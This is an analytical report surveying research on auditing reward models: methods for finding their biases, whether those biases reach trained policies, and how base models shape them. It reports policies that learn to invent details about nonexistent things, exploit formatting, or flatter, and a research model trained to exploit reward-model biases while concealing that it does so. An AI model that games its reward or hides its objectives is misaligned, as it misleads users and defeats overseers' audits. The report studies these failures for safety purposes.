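A proposed attribute can pass every test and still be only part of what the reward model prefers. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. These also fitted, but the rule was any three rising numbers. Testing only examples that fit a narrow rule cannot reveal that the true rule is broader. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this kind of confirmation bias in language models that form and test hypotheses.

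Wang and colleagues encountered the problem with questions about events that never happened. The search found that an uncited quotation from an official raised the reward by 1.10 to 1.29 points. They suspected a broader preference, so before seeing the test results they wrote a new attribute by hand for responses that give specific but subtly false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap corresponds to a preference probability of 0.93.

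Even this description may be too narrow. The reward model might give higher scores to answers with specific details whether or not the details are true, and it cannot look up an obscure event. An auditor could test this by using questions about real events and adding true details to some answers and false details to others.

The published examples suggest a broader explanation for some of the other findings too, which is that the reward model may score almost any relevant sentence higher than a bare refusal. In one example, a user asks how to get into a sold-out concert without a ticket, and the original answer is "I can't fulfill that request." The rewrite keeps this sentence and adds one about the mistakes that get people caught. Several of the original answers about conspiracy theories are just as short, and adding the suggestion to see a professional roughly doubles or triples their length.

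Some evidence suggests that an extra sentence can raise the reward without adding anything useful. On questions about Python programming, ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by 0.88 to 0.96 points, while the judge showed no preference. A control in which the rewriter adds a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of each effect is due to the named attribute.

### A judge with its own biases

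The search can find only biases that the judge doesn't share. If the judge also prefers an attribute, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards it. The search could therefore miss flattery, since the three language-model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among those three, so the size of this problem in Wang and colleagues' search is unknown.

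A judge can also penalise attributes that people accept. Wang and colleagues kept only the finalists they thought people would find undesirable, and one of these was suggesting that the user see a mental health professional. Some readers would consider that suggestion kind, at least for a user who is frightened by what they believe. The attribute passed because Claude usually preferred the answer without it, which confirms that the two models disagree but not that the reward model is biased.

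The choice of rewriter seems to affect the judge's verdicts too. The judge's win rates differed between rewriters for 15 of the 17 finalists. In 11 of those 15, Claude Haiku 4.5, which comes from the same company as the judge, had the highest win rate. Haiku may make more tasteful edits, or the judge may favour writing that resembles its own. A second judge from another company would help distinguish these explanations.

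*BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar search to language-model judges. A teacher model examines cases a judge got wrong, along with the judge's explanations, and proposes biases that could account for the errors. An auditor could run such a search on the judge before using it, to learn which attributes it is unfit to assess.

People can remove false alarms by reviewing the final attributes by hand. To find attributes that the judge wrongly rejected, they would also have to rate a sample of those that raised the reward but failed the judge's test.

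### Using planted biases to measure what a search misses

Thirteen topics produced no finalists. The reward model may have no serious bias on those topics, or it may have one that the search missed. Researchers can test how well a search detects biases by planting one and counting how often the search finds it.

Wang and colleagues planted preferences for three attributes that simple text patterns can detect: openings such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge. Whenever an answer had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to its score in the first role and subtracted the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to represent the effects of all other attributes.

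Wang and colleagues tested only the first step of the search, in which a language model proposes candidates. It often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. They infer that the language model also proposes attributes that do not separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. If so, it may have mentioned "Sure" because the word is conspicuous. Repeating the experiment with no bonus would show how often it still proposes the attribute.

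Detection depended strongly on how many of the sampled answers had the attribute, and was most likely when substantial shares had it and lacked it. If every answer has headers, or none does, there is no way to tell from the sample whether headers affect the score. A rare attribute may not appear at all. If 1% of answers have it, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Each condition had only ten trials, so the detection rates are rough. Eight successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

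Later rounds can find attributes that the first step cannot. Five of the 17 finalists, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of sampled answers, so the language model must have produced them as variations or guesses. Nobody has measured how reliably the later rounds work, because the planted biases tested only the first step. A full test would run the whole search on a reward model with planted biases, and again on the same model without them to count false alarms.

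The planted attributes were also easy to see and describe. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers a harder test for a related problem. To let researchers compare auditing methods, the team released a language model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. Four human teams had investigated the original version. This model is a policy, so it cannot directly test an audit of a reward model, but researchers could similarly train a preference into a reward model and challenge others to find it.

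### Distilling a reward model into a rubric

Wang and colleagues look for individual faults, while Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI try to describe everything a reward model prefers in one readable document (*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026). Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for a rubric, or list of grading criteria, that leads a language model to make the same choices as the reward model.

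One language model writes candidate rubrics, and a second, the judge, follows each rubric to compare pairs of answers. A rubric's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the judge's preference probabilities and the reward model's. If the reward model gives the first answer a 0.8 probability of winning, a rubric that leads the judge to 0.6 has a loss of 0.09, while one that leaves it at 0.5 has a loss of 0.19. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write rubrics with lower losses, and the first model's instructions are updated during training to reflect which attempts worked.

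Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. The first learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A), and the second from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well (population B). According to the rubric for A, the reward model gives high scores to concrete results such as code and lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" are present, and higher scores to answers that accept the user's premise in a confident tone. The rubric for B penalises invented details, false claims to have used a tool, and long menus of options. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences may not fully explain the contrast.

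They also studied a reward model trained on judgements of how web pages look. The rubric put visual layout above whether the page worked, and in one example the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, while rubrics trained directly on people's choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in people's choices. But if both figures measure agreement with the reward model, as in their main results, a simpler explanation is that the first set should score higher because it was trained to match that model.

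At 76% accuracy, a judge using the rubric disagrees with the reward model on about one pair in four. Some of the agreement may not be due to the rubric, because a capable judge would often choose the same answer as the reward model without any instructions. Measuring the same judge's accuracy without the rubric would show how much the rubric adds.

Overall agreement also doesn't show that each criterion is accurate. A rubric could still score well if it contained seven accurate criteria and an eighth that made no difference. An auditor can delete one criterion at a time and see whether agreement falls, or treat each as a hypothesis and test it with rewritten answers. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that a single rubric can be too coarse when preferences vary by subject. A rubric learned from all of Wang and colleagues' topics together would probably not mention triple spaces, because their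 effects nearly cancel across topics.

### Explaining one comparison at a time

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's individual choices. The language model reads a prompt and two answers and lists "mechanisms" that might account for the preference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

They check each mechanism by rewriting the lower-scoring answer to add the feature, which should raise its score, and rewriting the higher-scoring answer to remove it, which should lower its score. They train the explainer first to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then with DPO to favour mechanisms that passed both tests over those that did not.

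For the evaluation, the explainer gave three mechanisms for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows the results, in percent, for the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 with a four-billion-parameter explainer. Contrastive Explanations, the method of Jiang and colleagues, chooses from a fixed set of attributes.

| Method | Adding works | Removing works | Both work | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
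| Contrastive Explanations | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 74.6 |
| Explainer before DPO | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 73.6 |
| Explainer after DPO | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 91.6 |

Feedback from the reward model helped with all three reward models. With the other two, the same explainer's explanations passed both tests 41.4% and 42.9% of the time. But the best result for any combination of explainer and reward model was 48.4%, so most explanations still failed at least one test.

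A pass is also weak evidence, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of mechanisms would pass both tests. The pass rate for irrelevant edits could be higher, since careless changes to a good answer usually make it worse. He and colleagues made random edits only to compare the quality of the rewriting, and they do not report how often those edits would have passed.

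Prediction accuracy measures how often a judge, shown one mechanism and asked which of two answers fits it better, chooses the answer the reward model preferred. A mechanism can pass this test without influencing the score. For example, if only the preferred answer mentions Paris, the judge will choose correctly using "mentions Paris", even if the reward model doesn't respond to that mention. The rise from 73.6% to 91.6% therefore shows that the explainer became better at describing how the two answers differ, but only the rewriting tests can show that the reward model responds to the difference.

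The rewrites can change more than the intended attribute. In one example, the user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer confusingly says that they have wings. To make the answer more direct, the rewriter opens it with "No—cattle cannot fly", which also makes the muddled answer clearly correct. The score rises from 0.30 to 3.03.

Another example reveals a real fault in RM-Mistral-7B, which rewarded the appearance of a worked solution. The prompt asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One response worked through several steps to the wrong answer, 24, and the other simply gave a different wrong answer, 4. The model scored the first response 4.8 and the second 2.4. Adding step-by-step working to the second raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing it from the first lowered its score by 3.6.

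To look for biases more generally, He and colleagues collected mechanisms from 50 pairs and kept those that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human verdict. This avoids relying on a language model to judge which answer is better. But a feature that is present when the reward model makes a mistake can still be desirable in general. For example, one of the six biases they report for RM-Mistral-7B is adding a precise statement of uncertainty, which is a fault only if the stated figures have no basis.

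The search was also less open than Wang and colleagues'. The instructions for writing the first explanations named length, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of the training examples came from datasets built around known biases. The six biases found included padding, polished prestige style and assertive wording. These may well be real, but an explainer trained this way is more likely to report familiar biases than something like triple spaces.

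He and colleagues then added the discovered features to rejected answers and trained each reward model to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. A control model received the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows percentage accuracy on two bias tests.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
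| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The gain over ordinary data was 2.5 to 5.3 points for the first two models, which suggests that the explainer had found features that misled them. For the Skywork model, the gain was less than half a point on either test. It started with the highest scores, so it may have had fewer of these faults to correct, or the explainer may have missed its remaining faults.

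## Whether a reward model's bias reaches the model trained on it

A reward model may give extra points for three spaces between words without the policy learning to write this way. The policy has to use triple spaces at least occasionally during training, or the reward model cannot reward them. The extra points also have to outweigh any other differences in score between answers with and without triple spaces. Even then, the penalty for drifting from the starting model may be strong enough to keep triple spaces rare.

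### What the best policy would do

Written out in full, the best policy under the penalised objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) scales the probabilities for each prompt so that they sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. As a response's probability increases, the expected reward rises at rate r and the penalty rises at rate β(log(π/π₀) + 1). At the optimum, moving probability from one response to another can't increase the expected reward minus the penalty, so the difference between these two rates must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives log π = log π₀ + r/β plus a constant, which is the formula above.

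Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers from the starting policy and adds 2 points to the score, and the answers are otherwise equally good. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e², or about 7.4. Its share rises to about 7.4 in 10,000, still below 1 in 1,000. A weaker penalty changes this completely:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the behaviour |
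|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.54% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so an auditor who finds a bias of 2 points can't infer much about the policy without knowing the developer's β. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

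A behaviour can also become rarer despite earning a bonus, if the alternative earns a larger one. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers open with flattery, which adds 2 points to the reward, and the other half open with a direct answer, which adds 3. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of the flattering answers by 7.4 and that of the direct ones by 20.1, so the share of flattering openings falls from 50% to 27%. Someone who had compared flattery only with a neutral opening would have predicted a rise.

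### Whether training gets there

Developers often use a β much smaller than 1. The experiments in *Reward Bias Substitution* use 0.02, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 0.005. With penalties this weak, the formula predicts that even a rare behaviour with a small bonus will come to dominate the model's answers if nothing scores higher. But the formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and real training works from a limited number of sampled answers.

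Each main training run by Wang, Du and colleagues generated 307,200 answers, from 600 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. If behaviours kept their starting rates, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per answer would appear about 31 times, giving training examples to reinforce. One with a probability of 1 in 10 million would have only a 3% chance of appearing at all.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how fast a policy learns once it has answers to compare. The key quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. If the reward model scores all the likely answers nearly the same, training provides little information about how to change the policy. The researchers prove a lower bound on the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount. This bound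 scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and very low variance. Razin and colleagues built one by compressing the scores of ArmoRM, which served as the true reward in their experiment, without changing their order. They compared it with reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. All scores were on a common scale.

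| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a less accurate reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

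After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These figures cover only six reward models, one of them designed to separate accuracy from variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. The theorem comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models is proved for a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer.

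The same reasoning applies to a single bias. If a share p of the policy's answers has an attribute worth b points, and nothing else differs, the attribute contributes b²p(1 − p) to the variance of the reward. A 2-point bonus contributes 1.0 when half the answers have the attribute, but only 0.0004 when 1 in 10,000 does. A large bias towards something the policy rarely writes may therefore affect a short training run less than a small bias towards something it writes half the time.

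The variance also depends on which policy the reward model is scoring. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, and which reward model worked best depended on the starting policy. To predict what training will do, an auditor should therefore test the reward model on answers from the policy it will train, and report how often those answers have the attribute.

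### Audited risk and the quality of trained policies

Zang and colleagues directly tested whether their audit predicts the results of training. They had audited reward models on the chat part of RM-Bench, measuring each model's risk as the confidence it lost under perturbations. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk models and used each to train two policies with PPO, both starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. One policy trained on clean prompts, while the other trained on prompts with perturbations such as typing errors and was instructed in ways that encouraged stylistic changes in its answers like those in the audit.

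GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. Across the ten reward models, the Spearman correlation between audited risk and the win rate of the policy trained in the perturbed environment was −0.881. The perturbations seemed to do more damage to policies whose reward models had looked more vulnerable in the audit.

With only ten points, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from −0.56 to −0.97, and it assumes the reward models are a random sample. Zang and colleagues instead chose them from the two ends of the range, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all reward models.

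If all five low-risk models gave better results than all five high-risk ones, but risk did not predict results within either group, the expected correlation would still be about −0.76, and a correlation of −0.88 or stronger would occur by chance about one time in ten. The result is therefore good evidence that the audit separates very robust reward models from very fragile ones, but weak evidence that it can rank the models in between.

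The experiment also doesn't show that any particular bias reached a policy. GPT-5 was told to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, format and language, so it would have disregarded a policy's new habit of using Markdown. If a reward model favoured long answers in both environments, both of its policies could become wordy and the comparison would not reveal it. The audit and the training used the same dataset and the same kinds of perturbation, so a prediction for a different set of prompts would be a harder test.

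### What policies learned from two reward models

Wang, Du and colleagues did look for specific behaviours in the trained policies. They trained two reward models, one based on a small Qwen model and the other on a small Llama model, using preference pairs from the same pool. The Qwen reward model learned faster, so they gave it fewer pairs, and both reached 79.8% accuracy. They then used each reward model to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy, with three random seeds for each combination. Their reference judgement was the average score of two larger Skywork reward models.

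The policies were asked 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 on studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. To answer the second kind honestly, a policy has to say that it can't verify the item.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 21% | 95% |
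| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The two reward models were equally accurate, and each was used to train the same two starting policies. Both policies made up more information when trained with the Qwen reward model. With the Llama reward model, both stopped answering most factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

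The scores predict much of this. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations. The Llama reward model scored the two about equally on the starting Qwen policy's answers. After training had changed that policy, the Llama reward model scored invented details 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations below honest uncertainty.

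Among the Llama policy's answers, however, the Llama reward model initially scored those with invented details 0.56 higher than those without, yet training cut the share with invented details from 95% to 30%. This is probably because the policy learned to give a third kind of answer, the advice on looking things up, which scored higher than either. The 0.56 is a rough estimate, because at most about 15 of the starting policy's answers had no invented details. Still, the result shows how an audit that compares only two kinds of answer can predict the wrong direction of change.

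The results were different for agreement with the user. Both reward models gave about the same score to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion and answers that didn't, although those that did scored 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower on the reference judgement. After training, the policies followed wrong suggestions about as often as before.

Best-of-n sampling can miss flaws in a reward model that a policy exploits during reinforcement learning. When the Qwen policy was trained with the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap between the reward model's score and the reference score. Selecting the best of up to 256 answers from the starting policy showed no such effect. Best-of-n takes little compute, so an auditor can use it as a first check, but finding no effect does not rule out a problem in reinforcement learning.

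#### Policies and reward models from the same family

*One Bias After Another* warns that a policy may receive inflated scores if its reward model favours the style of the policy's own base model. Wang, Du and colleagues found that, before any optimisation, reward models already scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher, relative to the reference judgement, than reward models from other families did.

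The advantage did not make the reward model easier to exploit, as measured by the share of each policy's gain in reward that the reference judgement did not support. At an equal distance from the starting policy, the average share differed by only 0.002 between same-family and mixed combinations, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10. This makes sense if the advantage applies to nearly everything the policy writes and so works like the free constant.

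By the end of training, the unsupported share was 41% and 43% for the two Qwen combinations and 61% and 66% for the two Llama ones. The starting policy affected this share much more than the choice of reward model did, although the reward model determined which behaviours the policy learned. Wang, Du and colleagues think the weaker Llama policy had less room for real improvement.

Malik and colleagues seem to disagree, recommending a reward model of the same lineage as the policy because performance can otherwise fall significantly. But they measured the final policy's quality, not how much of its gain was unsupported. Also, the reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* were trained on equal shares of answers from every policy family, which may have removed a disadvantage that usually comes with pairing a reward model and policy of different lineages.

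Only the policy training was repeated with different seeds, so the contrast between inventing and deflecting comes from just two reward models. All the models in the main experiment had one to two billion parameters.

### When removing one bias creates another

A preference in the reward model can also have no visible effect until the developer changes something else. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that *One Bias After Another* found to prefer direct answers to hedged ones. After ordinary training, the policy expressed about as much confidence as before. When the researchers subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, the policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but did not change on multiple-choice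 questions.

*Reward Bias Substitution* interprets this result to mean that the penalty blocked one way of raising the score, so the policy learned another. The penalty could also have discouraged hedging directly. At 8 points per 100 tokens, dropping a ten-token hedge saves the policy 0.8 points, however the reward model scores hedging. In either case, the correction would have passed an audit that checked only for length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing any such correction on at least two policies and reporting changes in confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

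### Behaviour that spreads beyond the reward

The formula for the best policy treats every prompt separately, so a reward given on one kind of prompt doesn't change the answers to other kinds. But real policies use the same weights for every prompt, so habits rewarded on some prompts can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

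The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without that personality, where the reward signal did not apply. OpenAI later found many examples that mentioned goblins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, so the habit may have passed from one model to the next through text the first had written. The investigation is good evidence that a small bias towards particular words can reach a deployed model. Because it started from a habit that people had already noticed, it can't show how often such biases fail to reach one.

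In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented documents that described the supposed biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit many, but not all, of those biases. The finished model also acted on the biases left out of this second stage, which had appeared only in the documents.

This is another way for a bias to reach the policy, which the conditions at the start of this section don't cover. A policy normally adopts a behaviour only after producing it by chance and receiving a reward for it. But a policy that has learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, and has read which behaviours they score highly, could adopt a behaviour that training never rewarded. An audit of the reward model would still identify the behaviour, but how often it appeared in training would no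 longer predict whether the policy adopts it.

The case is artificial because the researchers deliberately wrote the documents, made the biases explicit and trained the model to exploit one bias after another. The experiment shows that a language model can generalise in this way, but not that ordinary training on a flawed reward model would cause it to.

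## How much reward models differ and where the differences come from

An audit result for one reward model applies to another only if the two share the relevant preference, and public reward models often disagree. Christian and colleagues used ten of them to rank the items on the EloEverything website. On average, two models agreed on which of two items to rank higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but GRM-Llama3-8B's top item was "Sports bra" and ArmoRM's was the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

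Differences between reward models can come from four sources. Developers choose the first three: the base model, the preference data and the training recipe, meaning the loss function, the learning rate and similar settings. The fourth is the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs.

If researchers change one possible source of difference and hold the others fixed, any difference between the resulting reward models beyond what chance produces must come from that change. Comparing released models shows only which differences occur together, because developers usually change several things at once.

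### Ten released models

The table lists the ten models and their RewardBench ranks in January 2025. The last column gives the standard deviation of each model's scores across all one-token answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

| Reward model | Base model | Parameters (billions) | Developer | Rank | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 | nicolinho | 2 | 0.44 |
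| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27 | Skywork | 3 | 1.01 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 | Skywork | 5 | 3.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8 | Skywork | 10 | 2.39 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 | nicolinho | 11 | 3.09 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 | LxzGordon | 12 | 0.18 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8 | Ray2333 | 17 | 0.88 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | 3 | Ray2333 | 19 | 1.61 |
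| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Llama 3 | 8 | RLHFlow | 20 | under 0.04 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 | 2 | Ray2333 | 31 | 1.40 |

Christian and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens, then tested whether pairs with something in common, such as a base model, had more similar rankings. Whether a pair shared a base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in similarity.

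It is hard to say what accounts for the rest. A shared developer, a similar number of parameters and a similar RewardBench rank each predicted similarity too, but these factors overlap with one another and with base model. The three largest models are all built on Gemma and hold the three highest ranks, while every Llama-based model has eight billion parameters or fewer. When Christian and colleagues put all four factors into one regression, nearly all the explanatory power came from rank. The best regression used only rank and base model and explained 80% of the variance, with a coefficient of 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base model.

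They infer that the base model matters even after adjusting for rank. This regression is weak evidence for that, since the base model's effect was not significant at the 0.05 level when all four factors were included. But the small coefficient may understate the base model's effect, because a model's rank depends on its base model, data and recipe. If a better base model improves both the rank and the answers, adjusting for rank removes part of the base model's effect.

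The 27% also depends on which models are in the sample. If all ten had been built on Llama, the choice between Llama and Gemma could not have explained any of the variance. The regression had no direct measure of preference data, recipe or seed, so their contributions are part of the remaining variance, along with any effects specific to a single question.

Two of the ten models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, allow a closer comparison because they are similar in size and their developer trained both on the same preference data. GRM-Gemma2-2B ranked "LOVE" first, while GRM-Llama3.2-3B ranked "freedom" first. Skywork and nicolinho also released models based on both Gemma and Llama, but their Gemma models are more than three times as large as their Llama models.

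### Agency and communion

In the follow-up study, Christian and colleagues found that "love" and "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. They tested the same ten models on 54 prompts, and those built on Llama favoured agency words while those built on Gemma favoured communion words.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, which Christian and colleagues call medium. If each group's results follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

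The preference is also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

On the lists for moral foundations, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on positive prompts, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Christian and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all five foundations. Ten models can be divided into a group of four and a group of six in only 210 ways, so a test that shuffled whole models between the groups could not give a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. The smaller values must come from treating a model's results on different prompts as separate evidence. They show that these ten models differ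 consistently across such prompts, but not that all Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ.

Christian and colleagues call these differences value biases. Under this report's definition of bias they are only differences, because there is no reference judgement of whether "freedom" or "love" is the better answer. The researchers also didn't train any policies, so their results don't show that a language model trained with a Llama-based reward model would talk more about freedom.

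### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should be present in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the order reversed on negative prompts, as it had in the reward models. The split appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers use to build reward models, and in the versions that had only been pretrained, so it existed before these models were trained on human preferences.

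To check other sizes, they treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, like the one in DPO. On its own, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities takes extreme values for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. If a piece of code has probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, the log ratio is much larger, at 13.8, but the score is only 0.000007.

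They compared each of three Gemma 2 models with each of seven Llama 3 models on the question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always among the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap mostly grew with the size of either model. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same ten models, and they cover only one question. But models of such different sizes are unlikely to all differ in the same direction by chance.

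### Training on identical data

The released reward models also differ in data and training recipe, so this evidence doesn't prove that the base model causes the difference between them. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both.

In one experiment they trained both models on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork and scored the agency and communion words every 1,000 steps. The Llama-based model ranked agency words higher throughout, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints as each model moved towards the other. For example, the Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families"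 and lowered it for "accuracy". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and had not closed by the end.

Replacing the base model changed the reward model's preferences even though the data and settings stayed the same, which is much better evidence of a cause than the comparison of released models. The experiment can't show which property of the base model was responsible, because the two base models differ in size, vocabulary, pretraining data and instruction tuning. With identical settings, a learning rate that suits one base model may also leave the other undertrained and closer to where it began.

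#### More preference data

Christian and colleagues repeated the training with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap between the two base models, and they estimate that overcoming it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

All the runs went through their data twice, so a run with more pairs also had more training steps. The extra steps could have closed the gap even if the extra pairs added nothing new. The Skywork run, where the gap stayed about the same for the last two-thirds of training, suggests otherwise.

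The source of the data made little difference to the gap, but it could still have changed the models' preferences substantially, since a dataset that moved both models equally far towards communion would leave the gap unchanged. Preference data can change a reward model a great deal, as Movva and colleagues showed by reversing the labels on pairs about refusals.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs will not always be enough. A reward model that Christian and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the other two did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it persisted with 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The gap between the released GRM models built on Gemma and Llama was also still large after training on more than 630,000 pairs.

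The GRM result may be due to the training recipe. The GRM models' developer kept the part of the base model that predicts text and added a loss term that preserves the model's ability to write, which could also preserve its inherited preferences. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. A test would require training on the same pairs with and without the extra term. They trained their own models with LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This could also leave more of the base model's preferences intact than full training would.

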